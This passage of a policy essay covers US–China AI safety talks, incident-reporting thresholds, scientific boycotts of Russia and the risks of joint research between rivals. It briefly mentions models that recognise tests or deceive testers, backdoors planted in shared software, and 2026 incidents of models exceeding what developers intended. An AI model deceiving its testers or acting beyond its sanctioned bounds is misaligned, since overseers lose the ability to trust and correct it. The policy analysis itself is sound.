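More recent statements suggest the opposite. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said AI would not surpass people for "a very long time". In December Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University said it would not match people for at least another 20 years. Colville contrasts these forecasts with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which expected superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. These few prominent people are not a representative sample, and companies can also use forecasts to attract investors or calm regulators. A new survey of AI safety researchers in both countries would be much better evidence.

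Zhang's forecast is interesting because Zhang, a founder of IDAIS, has had more contact with Western safety researchers than almost anyone else in China. Four months after giving the 20-year forecast, Zhang signed the London statement, which warned about cyberattacks in the coming year. So people can agree on a present danger while disagreeing about when AI will match general human ability.

### "AI" or "superintelligence"?

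The United States and China use different names for their official talks. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with a channel for "SI incidents". China's foreign ministry uses "AI" in both names.

The US government-funded broadcaster VOA treats "SI" as another word for AI, but most researchers, including Chinese scientists, use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. In January 2026 Yi Zeng, who was China's nominee to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the People's Daily that current safety methods would probably not work on superintelligent AI. Zeng wanted countries to slow the race towards it. If officials understood the American name in the researchers' sense, there would be no "SI incidents" to report through the channel yet, while an "AI incident"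 could be any chatbot's mistake.

What each side has to report matters more in practice than the name, and the experts VOA interviewed have different ideas about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a report when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's description would cover an agent that broke into a website without damaging anything, but Chan's might not.

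Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The three experts draw different distinctions, each reasonable, even though they can meet freely. Officials will have to choose a threshold, and Triolo points out that both governments first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents to them.

Lost contact did not cause the difference in names either. The difference appeared when the two governments were talking more about AI than they had in two years, and the Trump administration already preferred "SI" at home. But lost contact could make such a difference more dangerous if an official in one country received an alert and had nobody to ask what it meant.

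### Facts, fears and interests

More contact can help people who disagree about facts, but it is less likely to help those who know the same facts and want different things. A useful test is whether the two sides would still disagree if both had all the evidence.

| Question | Would shared evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can a model tell when someone is testing it? | Largely, if researchers run the same tests |
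| How likely is loss of control in the next few years? | Partly, because the evidence requires judgement |
| How far are Chinese models behind American ones? | Partly, because it depends on the measure |
| Are controls on chip exports a safety measure or a threat? | No |
| Who should slow down first? | No |

Views of the gap between Chinese and American models mix facts with fears. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind on benchmark scores in autumn 2026, down from about 15% early in the year. But benchmarks don't show how big a lead American companies would need in order to slow down safely.

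In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China is enough and got no clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing to China leads Americans to believe selective evidence of Chinese strength, such as ambitious plans that they mistake for achievements. Visits to Chinese laboratories might correct some of these beliefs, but would not settle how large a lead is enough.

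The dispute over slowing AI development was mainly about interests, as each government suspected that restraint would help the other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. According to Lee, neither government agreed to slow development when their leaders met that month.

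Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology. American export controls make this fear more believable. A scientist can explain at a dialogue why a model is dangerous, but cannot promise that Washington won't use the explanation to justify a new restriction.

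Agreement on the facts doesn't produce the same rules either. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao compares TC260's framework with Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies. Both address models that deceive their testers. TC260 asks developers to check safety during training, but its framework is guidance and gives outsiders no legal right to monitor them continuously. Amodei's proposal is not law in the United States. China's binding rules cover services offered to the public, although regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind those services.

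Governments can also change their minds without hearing from foreign scientists. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former director for China at the US National Security Council, says that senior figures in the Trump administration used to mock AI safety but began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed them on what its Mythos model could do. He also says that Beijing had earlier responded coolly to the Biden administration's requests for talks, then agreed once it saw little to lose.

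Scientific contact can still be useful. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks it is too early to treat AI as an arms control issue, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. Scientists could help produce that data. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side discusses a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate what each must disclose.

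A serious accident in China would be the hardest case. Judging by Beijing's handling of COVID, Schaefer expects it to close itself off rather than share what happened. Chinese scientists would then have the least freedom to share information just when their colleagues abroad needed it most. American companies have disclosed some of their incidents, but no comprehensive federal law requires them to inform the public.

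## Should scientists keep working with colleagues in a hostile or sanctioned state?

The answer depends partly on what scientists hope to achieve by refusing. A boycott expresses condemnation, but there is little evidence that excluding Russian scientists has weakened Russia's war effort or changed its policy. The evidence on boycotts comes from science in general, especially physics. In AI safety, the main worry is what a rival might learn, and some subjects are much safer to share than others.

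### The case for a boycott

A year into the full-scale war, Ukraine's National Research Foundation published a call from scientists in Ukraine and abroad to boycott Russian science. *An open letter from scientists of Ukraine and diaspora* (2023) asks journals and conferences to reject any work with a Russian affiliation or Russian state funding. It also asks publishers to cancel Russian subscriptions, suppliers to stop selling scientific equipment to Russia, and laboratories to exclude Russian institutions from shared facilities. It adds that individual scientists can refuse to review Russian papers, or leave the room when someone from a Russian institution gives a talk.

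The signatories give two main reasons. The first is that science supplies the technology for weapons, and universities train the people who build them. The second is that every paper or talk under a Russian affiliation suggests that the world still accepts Russia, which gives the invasion "a patina of normalcy". They argue that since athletes can't compete under the Russian flag, scientists shouldn't present under it either.

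*Sanctions against russian science* (Plastun, Vorontsova and Makarenko, 2024) gives examples of both problems. The president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, Gennady Krasnikov, sits on the country's Security Council and has said that scientists quickly developed new materials for body armour during the war. The Russian Union of Rectors, which represents more than 700 university heads, endorsed the invasion soon after it began.

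Some papers in international journals also describe occupied parts of Ukraine as Russian. *Science vs Propaganda* (2024), from Sumy State University in Ukraine, argues that Russia uses journals and publication databases to legitimise the annexation, and that existing sanctions don't prevent this. Editors therefore have good reason to check place names, but they can do so without rejecting papers just because they come from scientists in Russia.

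Opponents reply that a boycott punishes people for the acts of a government they can't remove. Supporters doubt that Russian scientists are as innocent as this implies. In March 2022 the Ukrainian foundation emailed 49,000 Russian researchers and urged them to condemn the invasion. Plastun and colleagues report that only 12% of the replies were supportive or neutral. They also cite an estimate, based on signatures on an open letter, that about 2% of Russian scientists had publicly opposed the war.

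In *Between Repression and Boycotts* (2025), Dubrovsky, a historian in Prague, objects to treating silence as support for the war, because anyone in Russia who signs an anti-war letter has risked prosecution since March 2022. Dubrovsky cites a poll from that spring in which scientists criticized the war more consistently than any other professional group. Science|Business' *Anti-war Russian scientists ambivalent over scientific sanctions against them* (2022) reports that the French biologist Patrick Lemaire surveyed more than 400 Russian scientists in March 2022 and found only two who supported the war.

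None of these figures shows what Russian scientists in general think. Most of Lemaire's respondents had signed a petition against the war, and the replies to the foundation came from people willing to argue with Ukrainians by email. The argument about weapons doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, though, because a physicist who hates the war can still train engineers who go on to build missiles.

Critics also ask when a boycott would end. The Ukrainian letter calls for it to last until Russia withdraws from all of Ukraine's internationally recognised territory, stops fighting and fundamentally changes its policy towards other nations and human rights. Outsiders could check a withdrawal fairly easily, but they could argue for decades about whether Russian policy had changed enough.

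### The case for keeping research open

Scientists at CERN and at DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, started the Science4Peace Forum in March 2022 to protest DESY's sanctions, which banned joint papers with Russian and Belarusian institutions. According to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), DESY also barred its scientists from conferences where anyone from a sanctioned institution was present.

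In *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023), the forum's supporters argue that such measures put no pressure on the Russian government and cut off colleagues who often oppose the war. They add that young Russians who can't attend a summer school in Europe will remember the rejection when they run their country's laboratories, and that others may lose interest in fundamental physics and take up military research.

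The physicist John Ellis sees CERN's sanctions on Russia as a break with its past. CERN kept working with Soviet scientists after the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and nobody there discussed sanctions on Americans after the invasion of Iraq. Before 2022 it had imposed sanctions only on Yugoslavia, in 1992, following a UN Security Council resolution. But Russia, the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so CERN could never impose sanctions on any of them if it always waited for the Security Council.

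Supporters of openness also think that scientific contact helps to prevent war. Ellis recalls that discussions during a visit to CERN in the 1980s helped delegates to a summit between Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan break a deadlock. Other contributors point to SESAME, a research centre in Jordan that brings together Iranians, Israelis and Palestinians. SESAME shows that people from hostile countries can run a laboratory together, but it has not prevented war in the region. Anyone who calls sanctions on physicists a failure because they haven't ended a war would have to say the same of scientific cooperation.

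Excluding Russia also harms other scientists' work, though how much depends on the field. Plastun and colleagues think people exaggerate Russia's importance, since only eight of the world's 6,835 most highly cited researchers in 2023 worked there. However, climate scientists need Russian measurements of the greenhouse gases escaping from Siberian soils, which even highly cited researchers elsewhere can't replace. At CERN, people from Russian institutions made up about 7% of the workforce on its main collider and experiments in 2022, according to Physics Today's *In Ukraine, science will need rebuilding postwar* (2022). They were solely responsible for one instrument.

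CERN's governing council decided in December 2023 to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus. In response, *A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024) proposed that scientists who had helped build the experiments should keep access to the data, and that papers should list all authors in the same way. It also proposed that organisers should let people join conferences online and pay for students from anywhere to attend summer schools. CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024 but kept restricted ties with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow.

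### Cutting off institutions but not people

According to *The conduct of science in times of war* (Hudson, Harayama and colleagues, 2022), most Western governments compromised by ending official ties with Russian institutions but letting individual researchers decide whether to stay in touch. This seems to have preserved a good deal of contact. Zhang and colleagues found that Russia's ties to other countries remained fairly stable, and they think personal networks kept its science from becoming far more isolated.

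Conference organisers can refuse an institution's money, exhibits and official delegation but accept its researchers as individuals. They then have to decide what to print on the researchers' name badges. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics (IUPAP) lets researchers attend under its name instead of their institution's. Researchers apply through the organisers, and the permission covers only that event. They declare that they are "not actively supporting war" and are committed to democratic ways of resolving conflicts. Before they can use IUPAP's name on a paper, IUPAP's council checks that the content has nothing to do with non-peaceful uses.

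The declaration doesn't mention Russia or Ukraine, which makes it safer for a Russian to sign but also less informative. Alex Buchel, a Ukrainian physicist in Canada, told Physics Today that he wanted a "litmus test" requiring anyone who hoped to benefit from collaboration or publishing to say openly that they did not support the war. Saying so could be dangerous. Leonid Rybnikov, a Moscow mathematician, spent two weeks in jail for writing anti-war slogans and said a few months later that the same act could bring several years in prison.

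Large physics experiments had a similar problem with their author lists. Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship* reports that Belle II, an experiment in Japan with about 1,000 physicists, stopped printing anyone's affiliation or national funder. The CERN experiments kept affiliations but replaced the names of Russian and Belarusian institutions with "an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN", which made those institutions' staff easy to pick out.

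The compromise fails when a researcher can't take part without an employer. Dmitry Kazakov, a physicist in Dubna, writes in the forum's collection that the Russian authorities who fund conference travel don't accept a blank or IUPAP affiliation. Scientists may therefore have to choose between a Russian affiliation that the conference refuses and a neutral one that would lose them the travel money. Experimental work is even harder to continue than theory, because a theorist can carry on by email, but an experimental physicist at CERN loses their computing account when their institution's agreement ends. An anonymous Russian scientist called it "hypocrisy" for CERN to claim that it was acting only against institutions.

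Not everyone on the other side accepts a neutral badge either. Oleksandr Gamayun, a Ukrainian physicist in Warsaw, paused work with close Russian colleagues because he saw their affiliation as representing the regime. He hoped they would move abroad.

Dubrovsky proposes a narrower blacklist, covering only institutions whose leaders are completely controlled by the security forces. Foreign scientists could still work with other institutions on climate or public health, under open agreements that protect them from government interference. That protection would be hard to provide now that Russia's security service must approve civilian research with foreigners.

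### What have the measures achieved?

A boycott expresses condemnation as soon as someone announces it. DESY's chairman, Helmut Dosch, said the laboratory had wanted to send "a clear signal". Most of the Russians in Lemaire's survey agreed or were neutral when asked whether sanctions on institutions were a "necessary ill", so at least some opponents of the war understood the signal. But most also strongly agreed that limiting collaboration was "targeting the wrong population". Lemaire ran the survey after reading that even liberal Serbian scientists came to resent the West when it isolated them in the 1990s. Cutting only official ties expresses much the same condemnation as a full boycott and probably causes less resentment.

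The measures don't appear to have changed Russian policy. Hudson and colleagues describe the hope that Russian scientists, once cut off, would put pressure on the Kremlin. More than four years later the war continues, and there is no sign that such pressure has had an effect. Boycotts seem more promising when they make a small demand that the other side can easily grant. In 1975 the Soviet authorities could easily let Alexander Lerner into a conference in Tbilisi. Later Western scientists campaigned for the dissident physicists Andrei Sakharov and Yuri Orlov, again with demands about how the state treated particular people. Staff at Russian universities may badly want to go to conferences, but their universities can't end the war in Ukraine.

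It is harder to judge whether the measures have weakened the war effort. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, concludes that isolation has not weakened Russian natural science or technology but has seriously damaged the humanities and social sciences, whose scholars relied on foreign contacts and now rarely attend international conferences. The state gave technical fields money and priority, and China replaced some of what they had lost. Skoltech, the Moscow university on the US sanctions list, received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022. By 2026 it had more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres.

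Orlova heads the émigré website T-invariant and is no defender of the Russian government. But signed agreements don't show how much research takes place, and nobody knows what Russian laboratories would have achieved without sanctions. Plastun and colleagues argue that the sanctions are working because Russia now produces fewer papers and citations and holds fewer conferences. These declines are evidence that Russian science has been harmed, but they don't show that the Russian army has been.

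Restrictions on equipment probably matter more than restrictions on speakers. Kazakov reports that a lack of European parts delayed a new particle collider in Dubna. CISRus' *Confrontation or Obscurity?* (2024) cites 2022 estimates that 45% of Russian scientists in the natural, technical and medical sciences had run into problems with their work, and describes material restrictions as the most painful. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, says that scientists on Russian military projects don't publish in open journals. If so, a ban on papers and talks mainly affects scientists outside those projects.

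Dubrovsky draws on a survey of 1,967 Russian scientists, three-quarters of whom had felt the effects of a boycott at least once. The survey covered only productive authors with international careers, so it can't show that they suffered more than other Russian scientists. But a conference ban would do little harm to a scientist who never publishes or travels abroad.

### What could a rival learn from AI safety research?

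The United States and China are not at war with each other, so the argument about AI safety research is less about guilt and more about secrets. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in working with a rival:

- Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, improved both safety and performance.
- The rival may benefit more than its partner and catch up.
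- The work may reveal secrets about something other than AI. To estimate how badly an AI cyberattack could damage a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know a lot about that infrastructure.
- A partner may abuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then assessed four areas of research. The table summarises three of them.

| Danger | Verification methods | Shared protocols | Tests of AI models |
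|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Unlikely, though some methods may uncover new properties of a model | Very unlikely, because protocols record existing knowledge | Unlikely directly, but a hard test can become a target for developers |
| Help for the rival | Small if both sides already know the claim they are checking | Minimal | Real if testers share ways to draw out a model's full ability |
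| Exposure of secrets | Real for inspections of data centres and chips | Small if the text stays general | Real for cyberattacks, small for false or biased answers |
| Openings for harm | A backdoor could let a country fake compliance | No access to AI systems, but countries can bend standards in their favour | Joint testing may give a partner access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues favour research on verification methods, such as ways to check how much computing power a developer used for training, because these methods can be limited to confirming what a developer has already stated. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could likewise check one claim and reveal little else. Each side would also have more reason to trust a method it had helped to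 design. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control.

Some of the most useful checks may also be the riskiest. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre will probably also see its security systems, and designing a monitoring device for a chip can require detailed knowledge of the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people to find flaws. That would make backdoors easier to discover, but it wouldn't limit what an inspector sees.

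Shared protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting AI incidents or for protecting model weights from theft. Two countries can agree on a protocol, such as a common definition of an "AI incident", and then apply it separately, so neither has to open its laboratories to the other. The main danger is political misuse. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted internationally and that China could then impose on foreign firms, though they consider such misuse an exception.

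Testing methods are harder to share because the same technique can reveal a model's abilities and improve them. When researchers told language models to "think step by step", the models did much better on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their systems. A method for measuring how well a model can hack may therefore help a rival build a model that hacks better. Matt Sheehan's proposal for exchanges on loss of control could probably avoid some of this risk. Scientists could compare ways to detect when a model has recognised a test without sharing the model or their techniques for drawing out its hacking skills.

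Bucknall and colleagues also thought cooperation would be harder in the fourth area, shared infrastructure, partly because a partner could use a joint computing centre to build something harmful. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid cooperating on testing or infrastructure altogether.

Their ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they didn't compare the benefits of cooperation in each area. Several also have a professional interest in such cooperation. Two were at the Safe AI Forum, which hosts IDAIS, and Yoshua Bengio was another co-author. AI systems have become much better at cyberattacks since the 2025 analysis, so joint testing of those abilities has probably become more sensitive.

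### Are safety talks a cover for rivalry?

Choosing a safe subject doesn't show whether the other side is sincere. Critics in Washington, such as Bill Drexel, warn that China may use safety talks to gain time, and Chinese state media warn that the United States may use them to hold back China's technology.

These suspicions can't both be right about which country gains an advantage over the other, because talks can't improve both countries' relative positions. Both governments could still be insincere.

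Rivals can cooperate usefully without trusting each other's motives. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off without permission, whatever Soviet leaders intended. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

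AI accidents give the US and Chinese governments a similar motive. Even a government that cares only about winning has reason to stop its own companies' models from attacking its own networks. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot went beyond what their developers had intended in training or tests. After years of frustrating talks between the two countries, Welch expected little from the meeting between Trump and Xi that September, but he wanted them to start building communication channels before the risks grew.

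Self-interest is a weaker answer to the worry that a government is using talks to delay. A government gives up little by holding talks or making promises that nobody can check. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether either country's military is complying.

A government's willingness to let others verify its actions is better evidence of its intentions than its statements at a meeting. This is another argument for starting with verification, since a country that only wants to look responsible has little reason to help build a method that could catch it cheating. A country could still join the project to sabotage it, so the scientists would have to check each other's work as carefully as they checked the AI.
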